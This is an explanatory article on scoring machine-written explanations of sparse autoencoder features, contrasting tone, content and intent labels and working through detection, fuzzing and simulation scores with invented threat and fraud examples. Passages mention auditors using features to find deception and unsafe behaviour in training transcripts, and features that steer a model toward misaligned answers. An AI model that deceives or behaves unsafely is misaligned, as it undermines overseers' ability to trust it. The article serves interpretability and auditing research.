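# Scoring automated feature explanations with tone-matched distractor examples

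## Feature explanations, and how tone differs from content and intent

Automated interpretability is the use of language models to describe what goes on inside other language models. Researchers often apply it to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many separate signals. One language model reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a short explanation of it. A language model then uses that explanation to predict where else the feature is active, and the explanation is scored on the accuracy of those predictions. This method can fail to distinguish between explanations when two properties of text tend to occur together. For example, harmful text is often also harsh, so an explanation about hostile tone and one about harmful content can get nearly the same score for the same feature. Texts with only one of the two properties, such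 as a savage film review or a polite note about a fraud, can separate the explanations.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A single entry in this list can be active in quite different contexts, which makes it hard to describe. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network whose encoder converts the list into a much longer one that is mostly zeros. Each entry in the longer list is a feature. The SAE's decoder turns the longer list back into an approximation of the original activations. The SAE is trained to make this approximation close while using few features. One SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B has about 131,000 features, of which only a few dozen are above zero at a typical token.

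A feature "fires" when its value is above zero. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, writes the set of features that fire on a text $s$ at layer $\ell$ as

$$F_\ell(s) = \{\, i : a_i^{(\ell)}(s) > 0 \,\},$$

where $a_i^{(\ell)}(s)$ is the value of feature $i$ at the last token of the text. Other researchers count a text as activating if the feature fires on any token in it. The choice makes a difference: under the any-token rule, one insult in a long and courteous letter can be enough.

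### How an explainer writes an explanation, and why a scorer tests it

The method goes back to OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, for which GPT-4 wrote and scored explanations of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built a cheaper pipeline for SAE features. They first run the model over 10 million tokens of general text and record where each feature fires. They then show 40 excerpts in which the feature fires, each 32 tokens long, to the explainer, the language model that writes the explanation. Brackets mark the tokens on which the feature fires, and a line under each excerpt lists how strongly it fires on each one. They instruct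 the explainer to briefly describe what the excerpts have in common.

Their prompt includes a worked example in which the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the explanation given is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." This explanation combines a type of phrase with a tone, and the three excerpts cannot show whether the feature requires the idiom, the positive tone or both.

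The quality of an explanation depends heavily on which excerpts the explainer sees. Many pipelines use only the strongest ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), for example, describes giving GPT-4.1 the 40 top-activating examples for each of 540 features. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written this way tend to be too narrow. For one feature, the strongest excerpts led to an explanation about buffers that separate or protect, while excerpts from the whole range of activation led to one that also included "buff" and the television character Buffy. A model sorting excerpts into activating and non-activating was right 74% of the time with the narrow explanation and 93% with the wider one. Wide sampling can also make explanations worse. For a feature about food and leftovers, it produced a vague remark about prepositions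 and articles, and accuracy fell from 89% to 54%.

An explanation is thus a guess based on a few dozen excerpts, and a fluent explainer will usually produce one even if the feature has no simple description. The second step tests the explanation by having a language model, called the scorer, use it to try to predict where the feature fires. A poor score can reveal that no short description fits the feature. Researchers also use scores to improve the explainer's instructions and to compare SAEs.

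The score means little unless the test texts are held out, meaning that neither the explainer nor anyone revising the explanation has seen them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses one set of articles for writing explanations and a separate set for testing them, with about 500,000 tokens in each. Two language models from different developers each write explanations and test the other's.

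A good score on such texts does not guarantee that an explanation will work on others. OpenAI warned in 2023 that even a high-scoring explanation could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it describes a correlation. Karne measured one such failure. A feature whose label names some content should fire on that content however it is worded. Karne took features that had content labels and had fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, then tested them on other versions of the sentence. The features missed the Serbian version up to four times as often as an English rewording, and nothing in their labels indicated this difference.

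### Three labels for one feature

Suppose a feature fires most strongly on threats, bullying messages and film villains' speeches. (The feature and the sample texts below are invented.) At least three explanations fit those excerpts.

- A tone label attributes the firing to manner: "hostile, contemptuous or scathing wording".
- A content label attributes it to harmful subject matter, whatever the wording: "violence, fraud and other serious harm to people".
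- An intent label attributes it to a writer's or character's aim to do harm: "someone who means to hurt another person".

An explainer given only the excerpts that activate a feature most strongly has little basis for choosing between tone, content and intent as the explanation, since a villain's threat is menacing in all three.

Machine-written explanations sometimes mix tone with content. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) lists features from a reward model, which grades the answers of other models. One feature has the explanation "derogatory, offensive, or illegal contexts". Its excerpts include a rude but harmless joke in which a bartender calls the customers a bunch of sausages, and calm advice to live frugally, move often and use aliases, which reads like guidance for someone hiding from the law. "Derogatory" describes tone and "illegal" describes content, so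 the explanation covers both excerpts without showing which property the feature follows. The explanation of a second feature from the same model, "unethical, illegal, or harmful actions and advice", is more purely about content. Both features lower the reward model's grade, by almost the same weight.

### Four kinds of text

Combining harsh or neutral wording with harmful or harmless content gives four kinds of text. The last two columns of the table show the prediction that follows from each label.

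| Sample text | Wording | Content | Tone label | Content label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threat: "Mention this to anyone, you pathetic worm, and I will break your legs." | Harsh | Harmful | Fires | Fires |
| A film review: "A witless, bloated insult of a film. The director should be ashamed of every frame." | Harsh | Harmless | Fires | Does not fire |
| A note to an accomplice: "Dear Martin, thank you for a lovely lunch. Mrs Hale, who is eighty-one, trusts me completely, so her savings should be ours by spring. Warmest regards." | Neutral | Harmful | Does not fire | Fires |
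| A recipe: "Simmer the lentils for twenty minutes, then stir in the lemon juice." | Neutral | Harmless | Does not fire | Does not fire |

The tone label and the content label make the same predictions for the threat and the recipe, so testing the feature on more texts like these can't show which label is right. The labels differ on the review, a harsh-harmless text, and the note, a neutral-harmful text. Both are distractors, which are test texts that a researcher chooses because rival explanations make opposite predictions about them. A feature that fires on such reviews and stays at zero on such notes fits the tone label, and the opposite pattern fits the content label.

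A neutral-harmful text has to state or clearly imply the harm in calm wording. If the fraudster had written the note to Mrs Hale herself, just as warmly but without mentioning the plan, only the fraudster would know about the intended harm, and the text would contain no sign of it for a feature to detect.

Both mixed kinds occur in real data. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) labelled 2,030 memes separately for incivility and intolerance. They define incivility as a rude, disrespectful or dismissive tone, and intolerance as content that threatens democracy and pluralism, such as prejudice, violent speech or stereotypes that disqualify a group. Half of the memes were civil and tolerant, 31% were uncivil and intolerant, 13% were uncivil but tolerant, and 6% were civil but intolerant. If we treat incivility as tone and intolerance as content, predictions based on either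 label would be the same for 81% of these memes.

The two expert annotators agreed on 88% of the incivility labels and 90% of the intolerance labels, so people can tell the two apart fairly reliably. A third annotator, who was trained but not an expert, agreed with them only 67% to 71% of the time. The proportions will not hold for other text, because the memes come from a benchmark for hateful speech and because intolerance is a narrower category than harmful content. For example, the note about Mrs Hale is harmful but not intolerant.

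### Content without intent

The intent label and the content label lead to the same predictions on the four sample texts, because the threat and the note have both a harmful aim and a harmful subject, while the review and the recipe have neither. Separating the two labels requires a text with a harmful subject but no harmful aim, such as a poison warning: "Keep this drain cleaner away from children. Swallowing it can be fatal." The feature should fire on this warning if the content label is right, but not if the intent label is. A text with a harmful aim but no harmful subject is hard to write, because revealing the aim brings in the subject. The texts that separate content from intent are therefore mostly warnings, news reports, histories and the like.

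A novelist who writes a poisoner's monologue does not want to poison anyone, but the character does. The intent label defined above includes a character's aims, so if the feature fires on the monologue, that counts as evidence for the label. Testing for the writer's own aims would require a narrower label and more test texts.

Auditors of AI systems already face this problem. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes searching training transcripts with SAE features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. The auditors flagged a transcript when a feature's highest value was in the 99th percentile of a comparison set. They then grouped the flagged transcripts and dropped groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it. They needed this step because a feature's label alone was not enough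 to determine whether the model itself was misbehaving.

An earlier article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, gives the same caution about features for lying, power-seeking and dangerous content in Claude 3 Sonnet. It distinguishes knowing about lies from being capable of lying and from actually lying.

More than one label can also apply to the same feature. Anthropic's researchers concluded that some features in Claude Mythos Preview carry both the content of a forbidden action and a negative connotation. For a feature about unsafe and risky code, the model's closest emotion directions were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", though the similarity was slight (a cosine of 0.13, where 1 means the same direction).

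### What a wrong label can do

Researchers may count a feature that tracks rudeness as evidence of a disposition to do harm, or dismiss a feature that tracks harm as a matter of style.

People and programs rely on labels in this way. *Less is Enough* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a language model a feature's name and some sample text, and asks whether the feature could be used to judge if a user's intentions are toxic. If someone has mistaken a tone label for an intent label, the model's answer will reflect that mistake. Features for harsh but harmless writing also appear alongside features for more worrying material. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) lists a "scathing review" feature and a "toxic persona" feature among the ten that most strongly steer GPT-4o towards misaligned answers.

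Some evidence suggests that features can track wording where an observer hopes to find something deeper. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes many SAE features as "boring" because they track syntax or the specific tokens that express a decision. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that fire more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Earlier researchers had taken this difference as a sign that the features represent reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the candidate features fired when the team inserted a few associated tokens into text that contained no reasoning.

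Ma and colleagues also offer a simplified mathematical account of why this happens. They write the activations on a reasoning text as

$$h = a v_1 + b g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the recurring word "wait", and $g$ is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread at random over $k-1$ other directions. The SAE's sparsity penalty, of strength $\lambda$, sets to zero any component smaller than $\lambda/2$. The cue sits in one large component and is comparatively easy to keep. The rest consists of many small components, and the cutoff lies $u = \lambda\sqrt{k-1}/(2b)$ standard deviations out, so few of them survive. The expected energy that the SAE recovers from the varying part is at most

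$$b^2 \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},$$

which shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows.

Harm might fit the same pattern. Fraud, poisoning and assault share little vocabulary, while hostile wording is similar across threats, so an SAE could learn a clean feature for hostility and only scattered traces of harm. This extrapolates from an idealised model of reasoning text, but it is a reason to consider tone as a rival explanation, even for a feature whose strongest examples all look dangerous.

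## How detection, fuzzing and simulation scores are computed

The three most common scores all compare a scorer's answers with the feature's recorded values, but the scorer answers a different question for each. In detection, the scorer judges whether a whole text activates the feature. In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit the explanation. In simulation, the scorer predicts a value for every token. The choice of question affects tone and intent labels differently, because a single word can be hostile, while intent may take a paragraph to become clear.

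### The test texts

Paulo and colleagues compared ways of writing explanations on more than 500 features. They tested each explanation on 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts, each 32 tokens long. To choose the activating texts, they ranked candidates by how strongly the feature fired, split the ranking into ten equal parts (deciles), and drew ten texts from each. They picked the non-activating texts at random. In most of these experiments, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct both wrote and scored the explanations.

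Sampling by decile makes the test harder. The narrow explanations written from a feature's strongest excerpts worked well for ruling out non-activating texts, but they missed more activating texts as the firing got weaker. Those misses would not have shown up in a test of only strong examples. Weak firing can also help show how a feature relates to tone. A feature that fires strongly on villains' threats might fire weakly on a grumpy email or a calm report of a burglary, and either example would be more useful for checking its label than another threat.

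Some features fire too rarely to test in this way. In the 131,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 30% of each layer's features fired at most 200 times in 10 million tokens, and 15% never fired.

### Detection

The detection prompt describes the scorer as a linguistics researcher and includes the explanation and five texts in random order. The scorer must answer 1 or 0 for each text. The prompt gives two examples of possible features, "male pronouns" and "text with negative sentiment", and the second shows that a feature can be a matter of tone. The prompt's sample answers are slightly inconsistent. For an explanation about positions in American football, they give 1 to a text about a tackle and a guard but 0 to a text about a defensive end, even though that is also a position.

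Paulo and colleagues call detection more "forgiving" than simulation because the scorer only has to recognise the right kind of text, without knowing which token activates the feature.

The usual way to turn the answers into a number is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

Here $P$ is the number of activating texts and $TP$ is how many of them the scorer judged activating. $N$ is the number of non-activating texts and $TN$ is how many of them it judged non-activating. A scorer that guesses gets about 0.5.

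The following example is invented. The scorer has the tone label "hostile, contemptuous or scathing wording" and six test texts.

| Test text | Feature fires? | Scorer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Shut your mouth, you useless little rat." | Yes | Yes |
| "Crawl back to your hole, you snivelling coward." | Yes | Yes |
| "You disgust me, and I will make you suffer for this." | Yes | Yes |
| "Come alone, or your brother dies." | Yes | No |
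| "The ferry leaves at nine from the north pier." | No | No |
| "A savage wind tore at the harbour wall all night." | No | Yes |

The scorer is right about three of the four activating texts and one of the two non-activating texts, so

$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{2}\right) = 0.625.$$

Its ordinary accuracy is four out of six, or 0.67. A scorer that answered "yes" to everything would also get four out of six, but its balanced accuracy would be only 0.5. This correction mattered in the first version of detection, which EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, described in July 2024. That version had 50 activating texts and 20 non-activating ones, so a scorer could have reached 71% ordinary accuracy by always answering "yes".

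Other researchers compute different scores from the same kind of answers. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score in SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs, as ordinary accuracy, which equals balanced accuracy only when the two groups of texts are the same size. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, on up to 50 activating and 50 random non-activating texts per feature. The AUROC is the chance that the scorer rates a randomly chosen activating text higher than a randomly chosen non-activating one. Guessing gives 0.5 for both AUROC and balanced accuracy, but an AUROC of 0.8 is not equivalent to a balanced accuracy of 0.8, so comparisons between papers have to account for which score each one uses.

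With 100 texts in each group, one changed answer moves balanced accuracy by half a percentage point. A scorer that wrongly accepts 1% of non-activating texts therefore loses only that much. But Paulo and colleagues note that activating texts make up less than 0.01% of the relevant texts for a typical feature, so in ordinary text the same scorer would raise at least a hundred false alarms for every text on which the feature fires. An explanation can therefore be too broad and still get a good detection score.

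### Fuzzing

Fuzzing is named after a software-testing method in which programmers feed a program faulty input to see where it fails. The scorer again gets an explanation and five texts, but some tokens in each text are in brackets. In correctly marked texts, these are tokens on which the feature fires. The scorer answers 1 for a text only if every bracketed token fits the explanation, and the score is again the balanced accuracy of the answers.

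The test also needs texts with wrong marks, and there are two ways to make them. In the 2024 version, EleutherAI took seven activating texts from each decile, marked five correctly, and in the other two marked tokens on which the feature had not fired. If the feature fires on "pathetic worm" in the threat from the previous section, "Mention this to anyone, you pathetic worm, and I will break your legs", a correct version has brackets around those two words, and a wrong one might have them around "Mention this". Both versions are threats, so the scorer has to judge whether the marked words fit the explanation. EleutherAI found that its scorer failed badly on the wrongly marked texts and suspected that the task was too hard.

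The newer method is easier for the scorer. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their explanations, describes a version that uses ten activating texts from each of ten strength bands and 100 non-activating texts. The program marks random tokens in the non-activating texts, so a wrong item might be a recipe with brackets around "twenty" and "lemon". A scorer can reject that item because the whole text is off the subject, which makes the score a less direct measure of whether the explanation picks out the right words.

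An explanation can score well in fuzzing while describing the wrong kind of text. One feature in Paulo and colleagues' study fires on linking verbs, such as the "is" in a sentence beginning "This is needed because". Its explanation described verbs that connect a subject with further details, "often in a formal or descriptive tone." The fuzzing score was 0.9, but the detection score was 0.43, which is below chance. The scorer could use the marked verb in fuzzing and ignore the remark about tone. No verb was marked in detection, and the rest of the explanation was so vague that the scorer rejected texts on which the feature fired and accepted others on which it did not. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both scores because a large gap between them can reveal that the scorer is answering correctly for the wrong reason.

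### Simulation

Simulation, the oldest of the three scores, comes from OpenAI's 2023 paper on GPT-2's neurons, usually cited as "Bills et al." William Saunders, who was also on the team, devised the scoring method. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) summarise the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. The team ran GPT-2 XL over 50,000 texts and used the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly to write its explanation. GPT-4, the "simulator", then used the explanation to predict the neuron's value at each token of other texts.

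Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the method to SAE features:

1. They took a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of a web-text collection, recorded the feature's value at each token, and rescaled the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. They selected the 20 fragments with the highest values and showed five of them to GPT-4, which wrote the explanation.
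3. They had GPT-3.5 predict the values for ten more fragments, five that activated the feature strongly and five that they chose at random.
4. They computed the correlation between the predicted and true values.

The simulator can produce its predictions in two ways. In the token-by-token method it writes out a number for each token, which is slow. In the all-at-once method, researchers give it the whole text with every value left blank and read off the probability it assigns to each number from 0 to 10 at each blank. If $p_k$ is the probability of the number $k$, the predicted value is the average

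$$\hat a = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k\,p_k.$$

A simulator that splits its probability evenly between 0 and 10 thus predicts 5. The all-at-once method needs these probabilities, and Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-3.5 because OpenAI's public interface did not provide them for GPT-4.

The score is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes it as

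$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}},$$

where $a_{st}$ is the true value at token $t$ of text $s$, $\hat a_{st}$ is the predicted value, and $\bar a$ and $\bar{\hat a}$ are the averages over all tokens in all texts. The correlation is "pooled", meaning that the tokens of every text go into one calculation. A perfect match gives 1 and an unrelated prediction gives about 0. Doubling every prediction, or adding 3 to each, leaves the score unchanged, so the simulator only has to get the pattern right.

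A small invented case shows what this rewards. Take two four-token texts, "you pathetic worm," (with the comma as a token) and "simmer the lentils for". The feature has the values 0, 8, 8, 0 on the first and zero throughout the second. With the tone label, the simulator predicts 0, 10, 10, 0 and then zeros, and the correlation is 1. With the intent label, suppose that it senses menace in the first text but cannot tell where the feature fires, so it predicts 5 for all four tokens, and zeros for the second text. The correlation is then

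$$r = \frac{40}{\sqrt{96}\,\sqrt{50}} \approx 0.58.$$

In detection the two labels would tie, since both pick out the right text.

The figure of 0.58 is the most that any such prediction could earn here. Chen proves that if a prediction is the same for every token within a text, its score cannot exceed

$$\eta = \sqrt{1-\frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a_s)^2}{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}},$$

where $\bar a_s$ is the feature's average value in text $s$. The fraction is the share of the variation that lies within texts, so $\eta^2$ is the share that lies between them, which is one third in the example. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's published data, $\eta$ was 0.288 on average, although GPT-4's actual simulations averaged only 0.160. An explanation that identifies the right texts without identifying the right words therefore faces a low ceiling in simulation.

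### Top and random texts

The mixture of strongly activating and random texts, known as top-and-random sampling, began with OpenAI's paper. Atkinson and Feucht give two reasons for it. Neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample may contain almost no firing to predict. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, and the team wanted to know how well the method would work if researchers solved that problem. A high top-and-random score is therefore modest evidence. OpenAI described a score of 0.8 as meaning that the explanation accounts for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", but the explanation may not account for weaker firing.

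Cunningham and colleagues considered random texts the better test in principle, but they computed each score from only 640 tokens. When they used random fragments alone, the scores fell substantially, though SAE features still beat the alternatives. They required even the random fragments to show some variation in the feature's value, so the test never included a text where the feature stayed at zero throughout. If a feature fired on threats but never on film reviews, the test would have excluded all film reviews, so none could have counted against the tone label.

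EleutherAI raised a related objection, using the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only "stop" is too broad, but a simulator that marks every "stop" can still achieve a high correlation. Simulation scoring favours recall (the share of real firings that the explanation predicts) over precision (the share of predicted firings that are real). This was one reason EleutherAI developed detection and fuzzing.

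### Cost

The other reason was money. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each.

| Score | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
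| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Prices have changed since, but the cost ratios follow from the token counts. Simulation costs at least five times as much as detection or fuzzing with the all-at-once method, and around 30 times as much with the token-by-token method on Llama. The lower cost of detection and fuzzing makes it practical to test an explanation on hundreds of texts, including those where the feature fires weakly or not at all, and to score several rival labels for the same feature, each of which needs its own run.

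### How far the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues computed all three scores for 800 explanations of Gemma 2 9B features. They report Spearman correlations, which compare how two methods rank the explanations, regardless of the scores' sizes. For 81 explanations, they also had people rate from 1 to 4 how well each explanation fitted at least five texts.

| | Detection | Simulation | Human ratings |
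|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | | | 0.60 |

Fuzzing is similar to simulation because both test an explanation on individual tokens. An SAE feature is zero at almost every token, so predicting its values mostly means finding the few tokens where it is not zero. In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the tokens marked in a text are the ones where the feature fires. Paulo and colleagues argue that a prediction with two values, zero when the feature is inactive and its average strength when it fires, would capture most of the variation. Detection doesn't test where in a text the feature fires, which explains its weaker correlation with simulation.

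Even so, checking marks is easier than placing them. An explanation about web addresses that contain query parameters scored 0.97 in fuzzing and 0.19 in simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer could output "yes" whenever the marks fell on part of a web address, but in simulation it had to predict which parts would make the feature fire.

Some of the disagreement between the scores comes from the simulator's limits. When Paulo and colleagues replaced Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator on a smaller set of 100 features, simulation's correlation with fuzzing rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and its correlation with detection rose from 0.31 to 0.38. Simulation still correlated much less with detection than with fuzzing.

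The human ratings do not settle which score is best. The sample was small, and the top rating was for an explanation that "describes the activation of the tokens", wording that may have favoured fuzzing. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested the stability of the scores in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. When they varied the pipeline, detection scores were the steadiest overall and fuzzing scores were unreliable.

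The scores also use different scales. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, explanations by Llama 70B had median scores of 0.76 in fuzzing, 0.74 in detection and 0.29 in simulation. Random explanations had medians of 0.51, 0.51 and −0.02. A simulation score of 0.3 can therefore be ordinary for an explanation that does reasonably well in detection. Explanations by a human scored 0.75, 0.74 and 0.36, so Llama's fell clearly behind only in simulation.

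### Tone in a word, intent in a passage

Fuzzing can separate labels that score the same in detection. Suppose again that the feature fires on "pathetic worm" in the threat about broken legs. In detection, the scorer accepts the text under either the tone label or the content label. In fuzzing, the marked words are contemptuous but describe no violence or fraud, so a strict scorer would accept them under the tone label and reject them under the content label. If the feature fires on "break your legs" instead, the content label would score better.

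In fuzzing, a lenient scorer might accept "pathetic worm" under the content label because the words belong to a threat. The feature might also fire on a comma or full stop, which fits neither label. Even if it fires on contemptuous words in threats, it might not fire on the same words in a film review. The fuzzing score shows where in a text the feature fires, but a separate test is needed to show whether it depends on the harmful setting.

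Simulation could in principle capture degrees of harshness. If a feature has a value of 2 on "silly", 5 on "stupid" and 9 on "pathetic", a simulator given the tone label might predict the rise. Detection and fuzzing discard this information because the scorer answers only "yes" or "no". Simulation's advantage is probably small for most features, because the correlation depends largely on separating tokens with zero activation from those with non-zero activation.

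Intent is harder to test because the evidence for it may be outside the excerpt shown to the scorer. A language model processes text from left to right, so a feature's value at one token can depend on anything earlier in the passage. Paulo and colleagues recorded the values over passages of 256 tokens, but they gave the explainer only 32 tokens at a time, with the firing token anywhere among them. If a letter describes a plan to rob Mrs Hale and turns to lunch arrangements 100 tokens later, a feature for harmful intent might still fire on the arrangements. The scorer would be shown only a pleasant note about lunch, answer "no" under the intent label, and lose a point even though the label was right. A tone label is less affected because an insult that makes the feature fire is usually still in the excerpt.

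Paulo and colleagues expected their method to handle such long-range features poorly. They also found that modest changes in excerpt length made little difference to typical scores, but that result covers features in general, and a few that depend on distant context could easily be exceptions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses excerpts that contain the target token and up to 32 tokens before it. The scorer therefore sees the words just before the target, whereas in Paulo and colleagues' excerpts the target might come first. Lengths vary more widely on Neuronpedia, where Chen describes excerpts of 17 tokens for a GPT-2 SAE and 127 tokens for some Gemma features. The threat about broken legs fits into 17 tokens, but the short note about Mrs Hale takes about 35. Comparing a tone label with an intent label is therefore fair only if the excerpts are long enough to show the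 aim as well as the insult.

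## Why random test texts leave rival explanations tied, and what harder ones change

A tone label and a content label can get almost the same score even when excerpts are long enough to show both an insult and an aim, usually because of the choice of test texts. If nearly every text resembles either a threat or a recipe, the scorer gives the same answers under both labels, so the labels get the same score whatever formula is used.

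### A limit on the gap between two scores

Paulo and colleagues treat an explanation as a binary classifier that sorts texts into activating and non-activating ones. Two explanations of the same feature are then two classifiers, and the difference between their balanced accuracies has a simple upper limit.

Let $t(x)$ be 1 if the tone label implies that the feature fires on text $x$, and 0 if it implies that the feature does not fire. Let $c(x)$ be the same for the content label. The labels disagree on a text when $t(x)$ and $c(x)$ differ. Suppose that the scorer applies both labels correctly, so that its answers are exactly these values. Chen writes balanced accuracy as the average of two probabilities, which for the tone label gives

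$$\text{BA}(t) = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\Pr{}_{+}[t=1] + \Pr{}_{-}[t=0]\Big).$$

Here $\Pr_{+}$ means the share of activating examples that meet the condition in brackets, and $\Pr_{-}$ means the same for non-activating examples. Subtracting the content label's score gives

$$\text{BA}(t)-\text{BA}(c) = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\Pr{}_{+}[t=1]-\Pr{}_{+}[c=1]\Big) + \frac{1}{2}\Big(\Pr{}_{-}[t=0]-\Pr{}_{-}[c=0]\Big).$$

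Texts on which the labels agree cancel out within each pair of large brackets. The first difference therefore comes entirely from activating examples on which the labels disagree, and its size is at most the share of such examples, $d_{+}$. In the same way, the second difference is at most $d_{-}$, the share of non-activating examples on which the labels disagree. It follows that

$$\big|\text{BA}(t)-\text{BA}(c)\big| \le \frac{d_{+}+d_{-}}{2}.$$

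The limit holds for any feature and any two labels. It applies to fuzzing as well as detection, since both use balanced accuracy.

In a hypothetical test of 100 texts, the feature fires on 50, and the other 50 are random texts on which it does not fire.

| Kind of text | Feature fires? | Number of texts | Tone label right | Content label right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh, harmful | Yes | 46 | 46 | 46 |
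| Harsh, harmless | Yes | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Neutral, harmful | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neutral, harmless | No | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Harsh, harmless | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two scores are

$$\text{BA}(t) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{49}{50}+\frac{49}{50}\right) = 0.98, \qquad \text{BA}(c) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{47}{50}+\frac{50}{50}\right) = 0.97.$$

Both labels look excellent. They disagree on 4 of the 50 activating texts and 1 of the 50 non-activating ones, so their scores can differ by at most $(0.08+0.02)/2 = 0.05$. The gap would be that large only if one label were right about all five disputed texts. In this test the tone label is right about three and the content label about two, so the gap is 0.01.

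A gap that small is well within the noise. Its standard error, the typical amount it would vary across new samples of texts from the same sources, is about 0.022. With about 1,000 texts in each group, a true gap of 0.01 would be twice its standard error. Even then, only the disputed texts, about 100 of the roughly 2,000, would affect the comparison.

The calculation also assumes a scorer that makes no mistakes. With 50 texts in each group, one mistake changes a score by 0.01, so a single mistake under the tone label could produce an exact tie. If a real scorer's answers produce a gap larger than the limit, the scorer must have misapplied at least one of the labels.

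Random sampling can separate the labels when mixed texts are common. Herrmann and colleagues sorted memes by incivility and intolerance. If a feature fired on every uncivil meme and no others, a tone label would score 1. A content label would score 0.80, because it would miss the 30% of uncivil memes that are tolerant and wrongly include the 11% of civil memes that are intolerant. But mixed texts, such as calm descriptions of fraud and savage reviews, are likely to be much rarer in a random sample of web pages.

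The tie is hardest to break when a feature fires only on texts with both properties, for example on menacing threats but not on savage reviews or polite fraud. All of its activating examples are harsh and harmful, so $d_{+}$ is zero and only the non-activating texts can lower either label's score. If those are all recipes and ferry timetables, both labels score 1, although both are wrong about what the feature requires.

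Small tests make exact ties likely. *SAEBench* (2025) describes a test set of 14 sequences per feature: 10 random ones, the 2 that activate the feature most strongly, and 2 sampled with probability proportional to their activation. If the labels disagreed as often as in the invented example, about 59% of such test sets would contain no text on which they disagreed. *DECODE* (November 2026), a study of how automated explanations fail, still uses random non-activating examples for its detection scores.

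### Why broad explanations score well

Random texts rarely expose an explanation that covers too much. The feature that needs two properties is one example, and the "don't stop" feature that EleutherAI used in its objection to simulation is another. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trace the "don't stop" example to OpenAI's 2023 study, where an explanation covering every "stop" got a high simulation score despite its poor precision.

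Detection has the same weakness. Suppose that "stop" appears in one text in 500 and the feature fires on one text in 10,000. Out of every 10,000 texts, 20 contain "stop" and only one of those activates the feature, so the broad explanation has a precision of 5%. But it is wrong about only 19 of the 9,999 non-activating texts, or 0.19%, so its balanced accuracy is 0.999, compared with 1 for the correct explanation. In a test with 100 random non-activating texts, there is an 83% chance that none contains "stop" and the two explanations tie.

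Gao and colleagues warn that this kind of failure gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become sparser and more specific. In the example, if a larger SAE had a feature for only one in 200 uses of "stop", the broad explanation's precision would fall to 0.5%, but its balanced accuracy would still be 0.999.

Measuring precision with a language model takes a lot of computation, because most of the texts that could reveal a false alarm are irrelevant. Gao and colleagues therefore used a kind of explanation that takes less computation to test, a set of short word patterns with wildcards, which a program can search for in any amount of text. To build a pattern, the program takes a text that activates the feature and finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half of the original activation. It then replaces tokens one at a time with padding to see which matter. One feature's patterns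 had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had 0.06 and 0.05. This method suits the "don't stop" feature, but it can't settle a dispute about tone, because no short list of patterns such as "you pathetic" followed by any noun covers hostile wording in general.

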